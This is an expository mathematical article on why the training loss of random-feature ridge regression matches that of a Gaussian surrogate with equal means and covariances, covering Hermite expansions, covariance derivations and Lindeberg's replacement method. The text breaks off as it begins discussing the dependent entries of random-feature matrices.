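# Why the Training Loss of Random-Feature Regression Depends Only on Means and Covariances

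## What is random-feature regression, and what does universality of its training loss claim?

Random-feature regression predicts a number from an input vector. It passes the input through a layer of nonlinear units with fixed random weights and fits only a linear combination of the units' outputs. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed it in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which compare training points pair by pair and become slow on large datasets. It is also a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) uses it as a model simple enough to calculate exactly how a network behaves when it has more parameters than training examples.

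The outputs of the random layer are far from Gaussian. But replacing them with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances often changes the minimum training loss only by an amount that vanishes as the problem grows. Mathematicians call this universality.

### The model

The training data consist of n examples, each with an input z_i, which is a vector of d numbers, and a label y_i. Most of the theory assumes that the inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors and that the labels come from a "teacher", a fixed rule that the fitting procedure has no access to. A simple teacher is y_i = f(βᵀz_i), where β is an unknown unit vector and f is a function of one variable. Some papers add random noise to the labels.

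The random layer is a d by p matrix W. Its columns w_1, …, w_p are independent random vectors of length about one, for instance with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Each column produces one feature: form the weighted sum w_jᵀz_i, then apply a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. Stacked together, the p features of example i are

x_i = σ(Wᵀz_i),

with σ acting on each coordinate separately. Two activations recur in this literature. ReLU is max(t, 0), which sets negative sums to zero, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The vectors x_i are the rows of the n by p feature matrix X.

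The prediction for example i is x_iᵀθ, where θ is a vector of p coefficients. Training means choosing θ to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − x_iᵀθ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The first part is the squared loss averaged over the training data. The second is the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, with a fixed λ > 0. We write θ̂ for the minimiser.

The training loss is the minimum value of the whole expression, including the penalty. The data-fit term is the first part alone, evaluated at θ̂. The test error is the expected squared error of θ̂ on a fresh example from the same source. With one training example, one feature and x = y = λ = 1, the expression is (1 − θ)² + θ². Its minimiser is θ̂ = 1/2, so the training loss is 1/2 and the data-fit term is 1/4. Mei and Montanari call the minimum with the penalty the "regularized training error", while other papers just use "training error".

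### Terms used in the claim

We draw W at random once and then keep it fixed, so the remaining randomness in a feature vector x comes from its input.

The mean of x is the vector of average feature values. With weight vectors of length exactly one, every ReLU feature has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, while tanh features have mean zero by symmetry. The covariance Σ is the p by p matrix whose (j, k) entry is the average product of the deviations of features j and k from their means. If σ were the identity function, that entry would be w_jᵀw_k, so two features with nearly parallel weight vectors would be strongly correlated.

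The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The identity matrix has operator norm 1, while the p by p matrix filled with ones has operator norm p, even though none of its entries exceeds 1. The variance of a prediction xᵀθ is θᵀΣθ, which is at most the operator norm of Σ times ‖θ‖². So if the operator norm of Σ stays bounded as the number of features grows, coefficient vectors of length around one give predictions with bounded variance.

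A random variable u is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant K, the probability that |u| exceeds t is at most 2 exp(−t²/K²) for every t > 0. A coin flip with values ±1 is sub-Gaussian, but the square of a standard Gaussian is not, because its tail shrinks only like exp(−t/2).

In the proportional regime, n, p and d all grow to infinity while n/d and p/d converge to positive constants. For example, n/d and p/d are the same for a problem with d = 200, n = 600 and p = 400 as for one with d = 2,000, n = 6,000 and p = 4,000, so both can belong to the same sequence. Textbook statistics usually keeps the number of coefficients fixed as the data grow, so each coefficient is eventually estimated very well. In the proportional regime, the number of examples per coefficient approaches a constant instead of growing, so the noise in θ̂ does not average away.

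### The claim

The Gaussian surrogate replaces each feature vector x_i with a Gaussian vector g_i that has the same mean, the same covariance, and the same covariance with the signal βᵀz_i that determines the label. The labels, the loss and the penalty stay the same. Each g_i can be written explicitly as a linear function of the input plus independent noise.

The Gaussian features must also preserve the original features' covariance with the signal. Gaussian features with the right covariance Σ but no connection to the labels would contain no information about them, so using these features to fit the labels would amount to fitting noise. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the signal and features together with a single Gaussian vector that has the same mean and covariance as the pair.

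Let L(X) be the training loss with the true features and L(G) the training loss of the surrogate. Universality of the training loss is the statement that, for every constant c,

L(X) → c in probability if and only if L(G) → c in probability.

Convergence in probability means that for any ε > 0, the probability that L differs from c by more than ε tends to zero. The "if and only if" means that if one of the two problems has a limit, the other has the same limit, but it does not guarantee that a limit exists.

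Hu and Lu (2022), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved this in the proportional regime. They assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian weights, a smooth convex loss (such as squared or logistic loss) and a strongly convex penalty such as ridge. The activation must be odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), and its first three derivatives must be bounded. Their normalisation differs slightly, in that they halve the squared error, divide the sum by p instead of n, and work with √p·θ. Multiplying their objective by 2p/n and rescaling λ by p/n recovers the objective above, and the theorem still applies because p/n tends to a constant.

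What they actually bound is a difference in probabilities. In their normalisation, for ε between 0 and 1 and p at least 1/ε²,

P(|L(X) − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ P(|L(G) − c| ≥ ε) + (a power of log p)/(ε√p),

and the same inequality holds with X and G exchanged. If L(G) converges to c, both terms on the right vanish as p grows, so L(X) converges to c as well; the exchanged inequality gives the converse. The power of log p is unspecified, so the bound gives a rate of roughly 1/√p but no usable guarantee for a particular problem with, say, 600 features.

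Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove a version of universality that applies even when neither training loss converges to a fixed value. For any bounded Lipschitz function ψ (one whose rate of change is limited), the expected values of ψ(L(X)) and ψ(L(G)) approach each other, so the two training losses have nearly the same distribution.

Replacing X with the Gaussian surrogate matrix discards much of its structure. With ReLU, about half the entries of X are exactly zero, while essentially none are in the surrogate. With tanh, every entry of X lies between −1 and 1, while Gaussian entries are unbounded. When p is larger than d, the true feature vectors also lie on a curved surface of dimension at most d in p-dimensional space, because each one is a function of only d input numbers. A Gaussian vector with an invertible covariance lies on that surface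 with probability zero. The full distributions of x and g are therefore not close, but the universality claim does not require them to be.

### What the claim leaves out

The theorem concerns only the minimum training loss. The two problems attain their minima with different coefficient vectors, fitted to different matrices, and these vectors need not give the same prediction on a particular example. The 2025 paper *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, which studies fitting a function's derivatives along with its values, similarly restricts the Gaussian replacement to use "for the purposes of calculating finite-dimensional summary statistics".

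A proof of universality has to account for how the fitted parameter θ̂ depends on the training data. For a fixed θ whose weight is spread over many coordinates, xᵀθ is a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms, so it is close to Gaussian, with a variance that depends only on Σ. Saeed and Montanari explain why we can't simply replace θ with θ̂ in this argument and conclude that the average losses agree: θ̂ depends on the same x_i that it multiplies. Fitting pulls each training prediction towards its own label. With labels of ±1 and squared loss, for example, the training predictions form two humps, one shifted towards +1 and the other towards −1, even when the features are exactly Gaussian. Outside special cases, the fitted values on the training data have a non-Gaussian limit in both problems.

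Universality also differs from uniform convergence, the standard tool of statistical learning theory. A uniform-convergence argument shows that the average loss on the training sample is close to the expected loss on fresh data for every θ at once, and hence at θ̂. In the proportional regime, the two are generally not close. Mei and Montanari plotted an example with ReLU features, d = 100, n = 300, a linear teacher with label noise of variance 0.5, and a small penalty. As p grows, the training loss falls steadily and is close to zero once p exceeds n, while the test error rises to a peak around p = n and then falls. Universality compares one training loss with another, and both can be far below the corresponding test errors. Equality of the test errors is a separate result that requires extra conditions.

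### Hu and Lu's simulation

Hu and Lu illustrated the equivalence with two experiments, both with d = 200 and n = 600. They varied p from near zero to about five times d, so the number of features ranged from far below the number of examples to well above it. They averaged the results over 100 independent trials.

The first experiment was regression, with the linear signal βᵀz as the label, ReLU features, and squared loss with a ridge penalty. The second was classification, with the sign of βᵀz as the label, tanh features, and logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀθ)), also with a ridge penalty. Both experiments compared results from the true features and the Gaussian surrogate with the theoretical curve for the Gaussian model. All three agreed closely across the range of p, for both training loss and test error.

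Hu and Lu's theorem covers only the tanh experiment. ReLU is not odd, and its corner at zero also violates the smoothness condition. Hu and Lu describe the oddness requirement, which ensures that the features have zero mean, as a limitation of their proof, and they expect the equivalence to hold more generally. Their ReLU plot supports that expectation for a single choice of d and n.

*A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2020) adds a similar check at d = 400 with 50 trials per point, using ReLU with squared loss and the sign function with logistic loss. Simulations with the true features followed the Gaussian prediction, even for the sign function, which is discontinuous. ReLU has stronger support for squared loss with a ridge penalty, because Mei and Montanari proved an exact limit for the training loss with the true features under conditions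 that allow ReLU. Their result assumes that the inputs are uniform on a sphere and that the labels combine a linear signal, a random nonlinear part and noise.

### Why anyone wants the result

Replacing the features is useful because Gaussian problems have exact solutions. Gaussian comparison inequalities, for instance, turn a minimisation involving an n by p Gaussian matrix into one involving two Gaussian vectors, and this simpler problem often reduces to a few scalar unknowns. Wen and colleagues list several other tools of this kind. All were built for Gaussian data, and none applies directly to σ(Wᵀz).

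The original problem is a random minimisation over p coefficients. For the Gaussian surrogate, Dhifallah and Lu proved that the training loss and the test error converge to deterministic limits, which one can compute by solving an optimisation problem in only four scalar variables. These limits depend on the activation through three averages over a standard Gaussian variable and on W through the distribution of its singular values. The result holds for general convex losses, with p above or below n. The surrogate is especially valuable for logistic loss, which lacks the closed-form solution that lets random matrix theory handle ridge regression directly.

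Their formulas described the true features only if the equivalence held, which they conjectured and supported with simulations. Hu and Lu later proved it for smooth odd activations. Researchers still assume it in cases the theorems don't cover. For example, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a very wide random-feature network trained on the predictions of a narrower one, whose width grows as a power of d. They derive error formulas using Gaussian features, prove their theorems about those formulas, and explicitly assume that the formulas hold for the ReLU network.

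## Which Gaussian model replaces the nonlinear features?

For Gaussian inputs and random weights, the surrogate for the feature vector x = σ(Wᵀz) has a simple form:

g = μ0·1 + μ1·Wᵀz + μ2·ξ.

Here 1 is the vector of p ones, z is the same input that determines the label, and ξ is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn anew for each example. The coefficients μ0, μ1 and μ2 depend only on the activation. This model replaces the nonlinear layer with the sum of a constant, a linear layer and noise. The covariance of g matches that of x only in the limit of large d, and the derivation below shows what the match leaves out.

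### Expanding the activation

Suppose every weight vector has length exactly one, so that each sum w_jᵀz is a standard Gaussian variable. The natural way to expand a function of such a variable is in Hermite polynomials. The first four, scaled to have mean square one, are

h_0(t) = 1, h_1(t) = t, h_2(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, h_3(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6.

If G is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of h_l(G)h_m(G) is 1 when l = m and 0 otherwise. Any activation for which E σ(G)² is finite can be written as

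σ(t) = a_0h_0(t) + a_1h_1(t) + a_2h_2(t) + …, with a_m = E σ(G)h_m(G).

The series converges in mean square, so it can handle the corner of ReLU and even a jump. The constants in the surrogate are

μ0 = E σ(G) = a_0,

μ1 = E Gσ(G) = a_1,

μ2² = E σ(G)² − μ0² − μ1² = a_2² + a_3² + a_4² + ….

μ2 combines all the parts of σ that are neither constant nor linear, so despite its subscript it is not the degree-two coefficient. It appears as μ⋆ or κ⋆ in some papers.

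For ReLU, μ0 = 1/√(2π). G·max(G, 0) equals G² when G is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean μ1 is half of E G², or 1/2. It also equals σ(G)², so E σ(G)² is 1/2 too. Therefore μ2² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4, or about 0.091.

For tanh, μ0 = 0. Integration by parts gives E Gσ(G) = E σ′(G), and the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so μ1 = 1 − E tanh²(G). Numerical integration gives E tanh²(G) ≈ 0.394, which determines the other two constants.

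*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the constants for two more activations, the sign function and the error function (erf), which is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The last column of the table is μ2²/(μ1² + μ2²), the share of a feature's variance that is not linear in the input.

| Activation | μ0 | μ1 | μ2 | Nonlinear share of variance |
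|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 27% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 7% |
| erf | 0 | 0.651 | 0.200 | 9% |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 36% |

### The covariance between two features

Features j and k receive the same input, so u = w_jᵀz and v = w_kᵀz are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ_jk = w_jᵀw_k. Write ρ for this correlation and split v into ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·u′, with u′ independent of u. For a fixed u, the average of v² − 1 is then

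ρ²u² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(u² − 1).

The same pattern holds at every degree: given u, the average of h_m(v) is ρ^m·h_m(u). Hence h_l(u) and h_m(v) are uncorrelated unless l = m, in which case their average product is ρ^m. Substituting the expansion of σ gives the exact covariance matrix of the features,

Σ_jk = a_1²ρ_jk + a_2²ρ_jk² + a_3²ρ_jk³ + ….

Every feature has variance μ1² + μ2², because ρ_jj = 1. For two different features, ρ_jk is typically about 1/√d, because independent random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When d = 200, this is about 0.07. For two ReLU features with ρ_jk = 0.07, the linear term contributes about 0.018 to the covariance and the quadratic term about 0.0004.

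### Why the higher degrees collapse

A term's effect on predictions depends on its operator norm, so small entries alone do not justify dropping it. A p by p matrix has p² entries, and their effects can add up. The off-diagonal entries of the linear term are also small, but with p = 400 and d = 200 they raise the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW to about 5.8, compared with 1 for the identity matrix.

At degree three and above, the off-diagonal entries are of order d^(−3/2) or smaller. The sum of their squares over all pairs is therefore at most of order p²/d³, which vanishes in the proportional regime. The square root of that sum bounds the operator norm of the off-diagonal part from above, so that norm vanishes too.

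Degree two needs more care. The squares ρ_jk² are all positive, with average 1/d, and they fluctuate around that average by about √2/d. The fluctuations have no consistent sign, so they largely cancel, and the matrix they form has operator norm of order √p/d, which also vanishes. The average does not cancel. It forms the matrix with 1/d in every entry, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, p/d, along the all-ones vector. Altogether,

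Σ ≈ μ1²WᵀW + μ2²I + (a_2²/d)·11ᵀ,

with an error whose operator norm shrinks like 1/√d. The diagonal keeps the full contribution of every degree from two upwards, which is why the identity matrix appears with the coefficient μ2². (Mei and Montanari's formula for the surrogate's "covariance" also contains μ0²·11ᵀ, because it does not subtract the mean.)

Convergence is slow. For ReLU with d = 200 and p = 400, the discarded quadratic fluctuations have an operator norm of about 0.02, compared with μ2² = 0.09. Schröder, Cui and colleagues use the same linearisation in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged, and trace the n^(−1/2) error in their bounds to this step. In the quadratic regime, where p grows like d², √p/d no longer vanishes and degree-two terms remain.

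The piece along the all-ones vector comes from variation in the length of the input. If z is longer than average, (w_jᵀz)² tends to be larger for every j, so all the features shift together by about a_2(‖z‖²/d − 1)/√2. The variance of this shift is a_2²/d, the entry found above. Mei and Montanari place their inputs on a sphere, where the length is constant and the piece is absent. It is also absent for odd activations, which have a_2 = 0, so Hu and Lu's oddness assumption removes both this piece and the mean.

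ReLU with Gaussian inputs has the extra piece, and for p = 2d its eigenvalue is about 0.16, larger than μ2². It still has little effect on the fit. The input's length shifts all the features together, and a prediction includes this shift multiplied by the sum of the coefficients, 1ᵀθ. The mean μ0 is multiplied by the same sum, so a large sum would move every prediction by a large constant. Fitting labels of ordinary size therefore keeps the sum of order one. The shift then changes a prediction only by order 1/√d, so the surrogate can omit it.

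### Why the nonlinearity behaves like noise

Subtracting the constant and linear parts from feature j leaves the remainder r_j = σ(w_jᵀz) − μ0 − μ1w_jᵀz, which has mean zero and variance μ2². It is uncorrelated with every linear function of z, and its correlation with the remainder of another feature is of order 1/d. Mei and Montanari argue heuristically from these facts that the remainders should behave like independent noise.

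z and W fully determine the remainders, but the remainders act like random noise for a linear predictor because it has too few coefficients to exploit them. Quadratic functions of d variables form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, which is 20,100 for d = 200. The quadratic parts of 400 features give only 400 nearly perpendicular directions in that space, so most quadratic functions of the input are far from every linear combination of them.

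The remainders are also not independent of one another, because 400 of them are functions of the same 200 input numbers. Their near-zero correlation makes the covariance match the Gaussian model's, but showing that a weighted sum of them is approximately Gaussian also requires a central limit theorem for weakly dependent variables.

The noise limits how much of the variance of βᵀz a linear predictor can explain, and a special choice of weights makes this limit easy to calculate. Let p = 2d and let W consist of two orthogonal d by d matrices side by side, so that WWᵀ = 2I. Multiplying the centred surrogate g − μ0·1 by W gives 2μ1z + μ2Wξ. Each coordinate has signal variance 4μ1² and noise variance 2μ2². For ReLU these are 1.00 and 0.18, so even with unlimited data a linear predictor could explain only about 85% of the variance of βᵀz. For tanh it could explain about 96%. The ratio of signal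 to noise grows in proportion to p/d, so adding features averages out the noise.

### The covariance with the signal

Besides Σ, the surrogate has to match the features' covariance with the signal βᵀz. The signal is a polynomial of degree one, so only the degree-one part of each feature correlates with it:

Cov(σ(w_jᵀz), βᵀz) = μ1·w_jᵀβ.

The surrogate feature g_j has the same covariance with βᵀz as the nonlinear feature σ(w_jᵀz) at every d, because it contains the term μ1w_jᵀz with the original input. The even activation σ(t) = |t| has μ1 = 0, so its surrogate is a constant plus pure noise. In the proportional regime, a linear fit to the features |w_jᵀz| can learn nothing about βᵀz, even though these features determine z up to sign once p is large enough.

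The labels may themselves be nonlinear in the signal. Expand the teacher in the same way, f(t) = b_0 + b_1t + b_2h_2(t) + …. The covariance of feature j with the label is then

a_1b_1(w_jᵀβ) + a_2b_2(w_jᵀβ)² + a_3b_3(w_jᵀβ)³ + ….

Each w_jᵀβ is of order 1/√d. Over the p features, the squares of the first term sum to about μ1²b_1²·p/d, which stays of order one, and the squares of the second sum to about 3a_2²b_2²·p/d², which vanishes. Dividing the second sum by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is at least about μ2², gives an upper bound on how much of the label's quadratic part any linear combination of features can explain. With ReLU, d = 200 and p = 400, the bound is under 3% of that part's variance, and it falls like 1/d.

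So random-feature regression in this regime fits only the linear part of the target, and under squared loss the nonlinear part acts like label noise. For example, if the label is the sign of βᵀz, then b_1² = 2/π, so about 36% of the label's variance is effectively noise.

Mei and Montanari proved a version of this for targets whose nonlinear part is itself random, with no preferred direction. Their limit for the training loss depends on the variances of the nonlinear part and the noise only through their sum. They also compared three targets in simulations with ReLU features, d = 100 and n = 300. The first was z_1 plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with either (z_1² − 1)/2 or z_1z_2/√2, each of which also has variance 0.5. The test errors were very close for all three. The theorem does not cover the two noiseless targets, because they are fixed functions, so the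 evidence for them is numerical.

The surrogate keeps the label rule y = f(βᵀz) rather than replacing the labels with a linear function plus noise, which matters for losses such as logistic loss that depend on more than variances. The signal must also be specified. Wen and colleagues point out that one can often split the same label rule into a signal and a function of that signal in several ways, and that the matching Gaussian model depends on the split. If y = (βᵀz)², the signal could be βᵀz or its square. Choosing the square would replace a label that is never negative with a Gaussian one.

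### How the equivalence conjecture arose

The three constants first appeared in work on kernel random matrices, in which each entry is a nonlinear function of the inner product of two data vectors. *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) treated the case where a linear function approximates the nonlinearity well. According to Mei and Montanari, the eigenvalues then follow a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard limit for sample covariance matrices with independent entries. In 2013 Cheng and Singer handled genuinely nonlinear functions and found that the limit combines the Marchenko–Pastur law with a semicircle law. The semicircle law describes the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix of independent noise, so the nonlinear remainder already appeared as noise in their result.

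Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), calculated the limiting singular values of the random-feature matrix X. According to Hu and Lu, results of this kind show that the activation affects the limiting spectrum only through the three constants. But the spectrum alone does not determine the training loss, which also depends on how the singular vectors line up with the labels. Outside ridge regression, the loss is not a simple function of either the spectrum or this alignment.

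Mei and Montanari, whose paper first appeared in 2019, formulated the surrogate as a separate learning problem. They derived the limiting test error of ridge regression with the true features and stated that the same formula holds for the Gaussian model. They also simulated the Gaussian model with the ReLU constants, and the results fell on the curve calculated for true ReLU features.

Gerace and colleagues reached the same surrogate for general convex losses with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The method computes averages over several copies of the fitting problem that share the same data, then extrapolates the number of copies to zero. They assumed that the copies' predictions are jointly Gaussian and obtained the formula for the linear model with noise. They conjectured that this formula is exact for convex losses. With sign features, logistic loss,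 d = 200 and n = 600, the training loss and test error agreed with the formula for both the true features and the surrogate.

Later in 2020, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues stated the conjecture in terms of predictions in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*. They conjectured that if the features are only weakly correlated, the fitted prediction xᵀθ̂ and the signal βᵀz for a fresh input become jointly Gaussian in the limit, with their means and covariances unchanged. The conjecture covers coefficients obtained by minimising a penalised loss and two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. They meant it to hold for deep feature maps too, including trained ones whose covariances have to be estimated numerically.

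They proved a narrower result, which bounds the distance between the law of (xᵀθ, βᵀz) and the matching Gaussian law for a given θ whose coordinates are all of order 1/√p. For random weights and an odd activation, the bound is of order 1/√p. If a_2 is not zero, as with ReLU, the bound is of the same order when the coordinates of θ sum to nearly zero, meaning that θ is nearly orthogonal to the all-ones direction. The theorem does not require W to be random. It allows a few nearly parallel weight vectors, as long as the sum of ρ_jk⁴ over all pairs grows more slowly than √p.

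Schröder and colleagues credit the proof of universality for random features to both Goldt and colleagues and Hu and Lu. Goldt and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for a given θ, which does not determine the θ̂ that the training data will produce or the minimum loss. Hu and Lu filled this gap for smooth odd activations by replacing the rows of X with Gaussian ones and tracking the minimum through each replacement.

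## How does Lindeberg's replacement argument work?

J. W. Lindeberg introduced the replacement argument in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem, which states that a sum of many small independent random variables is approximately Gaussian. The argument replaces the original variables with Gaussian ones one at a time and adds up the errors. Fourier-analytic proofs long overshadowed it, until Trotter revived it (Chatterjee, 2006, *A generalization of the Lindeberg principle*).

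### Replacing random signs by Gaussians

Let s_1, …, s_n be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let g_1, …, g_n be independent standard Gaussian variables. Signs and Gaussians both have mean 0 and variance 1. We want to show that

S = (s_1 + … + s_n)/√n

has nearly the same distribution as T = (g_1 + … + g_n)/√n, which is exactly standard Gaussian. To compare them, take a smooth test function φ whose third derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, and compare E φ(S) with E φ(T). If the difference vanishes for every bounded φ of this kind, S converges in distribution to a Gaussian.

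Let H_i be the mixed sum in which the first i terms are signs and the rest are Gaussian:

H_i = (s_1 + … + s_i + g_{i+1} + … + g_n)/√n.

Then H_n = S and H_0 = T. The difference telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate terms cancel:

E φ(S) − E φ(T) = Σ_i [E φ(H_i) − E φ(H_{i−1})].

Each bracket is the error from one replacement step. The sums H_i and H_{i−1} differ only in their i-th term. Let R_i be the part they share, so that H_i = R_i + s_i/√n and H_{i−1} = R_i + g_i/√n. A Taylor expansion around R_i gives

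φ(R_i + s_i/√n) = φ(R_i) + φ′(R_i)·s_i/√n + φ″(R_i)·s_i²/(2n) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most M|s_i|³/(6n^(3/2)). The same expansion holds with g_i in place of s_i.

R_i contains neither s_i nor g_i, so it is independent of both. The expectation of φ′(R_i)s_i is therefore E φ′(R_i) times E s_i, which is zero because E s_i = 0, and the same holds for g_i. The second-order terms also agree, because s_i² and g_i² both have mean 1, so the two expectations differ only through the remainders. Since E|s_i|³ = 1 and E|g_i|³ ≈ 1.60, one step changes the expectation by at most about 0.43·M·n^(−3/2), and all n steps together change it by at most about 0.43·M/√n.

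The same count shows why the first two moments have to match. A mismatch in the k-th moments adds an error of about n^(−k/2) per step, or n^(1−k/2) in total. Unequal means would therefore give a total error of order √n, and unequal variances an error of order one, but unequal third moments give an error of only about 1/√n.

For example, if φ = cos and n = 100, then M = 1 and the bound is 0.043. The exact values are E cos(S) = cos(0.1)^100 ≈ 0.6060 and E cos(T) = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.6065, so the true difference is about 0.0005. It is so small because signs and Gaussians also have the same third moment, zero, so their moments first differ at fourth order. For skewed variables, the error is generally of order 1/√n.

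### From sums to functions of many variables

The argument never uses the fact that S is a sum, beyond the size of the derivatives. Chatterjee turned this observation into a general theorem. Let u and v be random vectors with N independent coordinates each, with E u_i = E v_i and E u_i² = E v_i² for every i. Let f be a function of N variables with three continuous derivatives. Suppose the third derivative of f in any single coordinate is at most L_3 everywhere, and E|u_i|³ + E|v_i|³ is at most M_3 for every i. Then

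|E f(u) − E f(v)| ≤ N·L_3·M_3/6.

The theorem also requires bounds L_1 and L_2 on the first and second derivatives in each coordinate. In the full theorem, these constants multiply any mismatch in the means and second moments, so they disappear from the bound when the moments agree. The bound doesn't involve mixed derivatives, because each step changes only one coordinate. For the sum of signs, L_3 = M·n^(−3/2) and N = n, which gives the earlier result. One can compare whole distributions of f by applying the theorem to ψ(f) for smooth test functions ψ.

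For a learning problem, suppose for now that X has independent entries, and fix the coefficients θ. The average loss is (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(x_iᵀθ, y_i), for some smooth loss ℓ. Its third derivative with respect to the entry x_ij is ℓ‴·θ_j³/n. Adding up the errors over all np entries gives a total of at most a constant times

|θ_1|³ + … + |θ_p|³.

Suppose θ has norm one. If its weight is spread evenly, each coordinate has size 1/√p and the sum is 1/√p. If θ has a single nonzero coordinate, the sum is 1 and the bound is useless; xᵀθ is then just one feature, which need not be close to Gaussian. We call θ delocalised if the largest coordinate's share of its norm goes to zero as p grows.

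### Why a minimum needs extra work

The training loss is a minimum over θ, and θ̂ changes whenever an entry of X changes. With one example and one feature, the minimum of (y − xθ)² + λθ² is

λy²/(λ + x²).

For fixed θ, the objective is quadratic in x, so its third derivative in x is zero. But the minimum over θ has a nonzero third derivative, which can be as large as a constant times y²λ^(−3/2). The ridge penalty keeps this minimum smooth in x. As λ goes to zero, the minimum tends to y² at x = 0 and to 0 everywhere else, so the limit is not continuous.

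With logistic loss, there is no closed formula to differentiate, so the derivatives must come from the conditions that define θ̂. Other minima are not smooth. For instance, if θ can only be +1 or −1, the minimum of xθ is −|x|, which has a corner at x = 0. In *A Simple Invariance Theorem*, a note written in 2004, Chatterjee (2008) called the need for smooth functions the method's greatest deficiency.

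The same note contains a remedy for maxima, which works equally well for minima. Write F(θ) for the average loss plus the penalty, and restrict θ to a finite grid of K points. The soft minimum is

−(1/(βn))·log Σ_θ exp(−βn·F(θ)),

where β is a positive number. It is a smooth function of the entries of X and lies below the true minimum by at most (log K)/(βn). A grid in p dimensions has exponentially many points, so log K grows in proportion to p. But n grows in proportion to p as well, so the gap is of order 1/β regardless of the size of the problem.

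A larger β brings the soft minimum closer to the true one but makes its derivatives larger. For delocalised θ, the third derivative in one entry is typically of order β²/(n·p^(3/2)), so the np replacements together add an error of about β²/√p. Taking β near p^(1/6) balances this error against the gap of 1/β between the two minimums, leaving a total error of about p^(−1/6), up to logarithms.

Hu and Lu instead used the strong convexity of the penalty to bound how far θ̂ moves at each replacement.

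### Results for independent entries

The first applications to learning assumed that all entries of X are independent. Korada and Montanari (2010), in *Applications of Lindeberg Principle in Communications and Statistical Learning*, studied the LASSO, which combines squared loss with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. They assumed that the labels were a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, and that the entries of X were identically distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded sixth moment. They proved that, for any two such distributions, the difference between the expected minima of the objective tends to zero as n and p grow in proportion.

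Korada and Montanari minimised only over a box. In the scaling used here, every coefficient of θ is at most a constant divided by √p, so θ is delocalised. They rounded θ to a grid and bounded the rounding error using the operator norm of X. Then they replaced the minimum with the soft minimum and exchanged the entries of X one by one. The third derivative of the soft minimum has no uniform bound, because the residuals y_i − x_iᵀθ can be large. They therefore proved a version of Chatterjee's theorem that only needs a bound on the derivative's average size along the replacement path.

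Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications*, removed the box in a related problem. They studied the minimum of ‖Xθ‖ over a set E of coefficient vectors inside the unit ball. This is a least-squares fit with all labels equal to zero, made nontrivial by the constraint that θ lies in E. The entries have to be independent and symmetric, with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded moment of some order above four. For compact convex E, they showed that the minimum is, up to an error smaller than √n, the positive part of

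E min_{θ∈E} (√n‖θ‖ + gᵀθ),

where g is a standard Gaussian vector of length p. This formula involves only the shape of E and the number of rows.

Vectors in E can have a few large coordinates, so exchanging every entry of X could fail. But a vector in the unit ball has at most k coordinates larger than 1/√k. Oymak and Tropp divided E according to which coordinates are large and exchanged only the entries of X that multiply small coordinates. They removed the few remaining columns with a separate argument.

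They also used the result to find when Xθ = 0 has a nonzero solution with nonnegative coordinates. With p = 64 and Gaussian X, such a solution usually exists when n is well below 32 and usually does not when n is well above it. In simulations with 100 trials per point, three other kinds of matrix gave almost the same curve: random signs, random signs with about 80% of entries set to zero, and heavy-tailed Student t entries with five degrees of freedom.

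Later results also covered the fitted coefficients. In *A Universal Analysis of Large-Scale Regularized Least Squares Solutions*, Panahi and Hassibi (2017) proved that the LASSO's average squared estimation error is universal when the entries of X are sub-Gaussian, and they also treated a broader family of penalties.

Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, gave a general way to extend universality from minimum values to minimisers. They showed that the minimum is universal over any subset of a box, even a non-convex one. For squared loss, coefficients of size at most L/√p in the present scaling, and entries with bounded sixth moments, their error bound is of order L²(log n)^(2/3)/n^(1/6). The exponent 1/6 comes from the smoothing trade-off above, and they did not try to optimise it.

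We can choose the subset to contain every θ with some unwanted property, such as an estimation error far from the value predicted by the Gaussian theory. If the minimum over this subset exceeds the overall minimum by a fixed amount in the Gaussian problem, then by universality the same gap exists for the non-Gaussian X. The minimiser for the non-Gaussian X must therefore lie outside the subset.

The argument requires the minimisers of both problems to lie in the box. Han and Shen checked this for ridge regression, the LASSO and a class of robust regressions by comparing θ̂ with the minimiser obtained after deleting one row or one column of X. The deletion moves θ̂ only slightly, and the new minimiser is independent of the deleted piece, so they could bound each coordinate.

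### What can be exchanged in a random-feature problem

The entries of a random-feature matrix are not independent, because entries in the same row share the input z_i and entries in the same column share the weight vector w_j.

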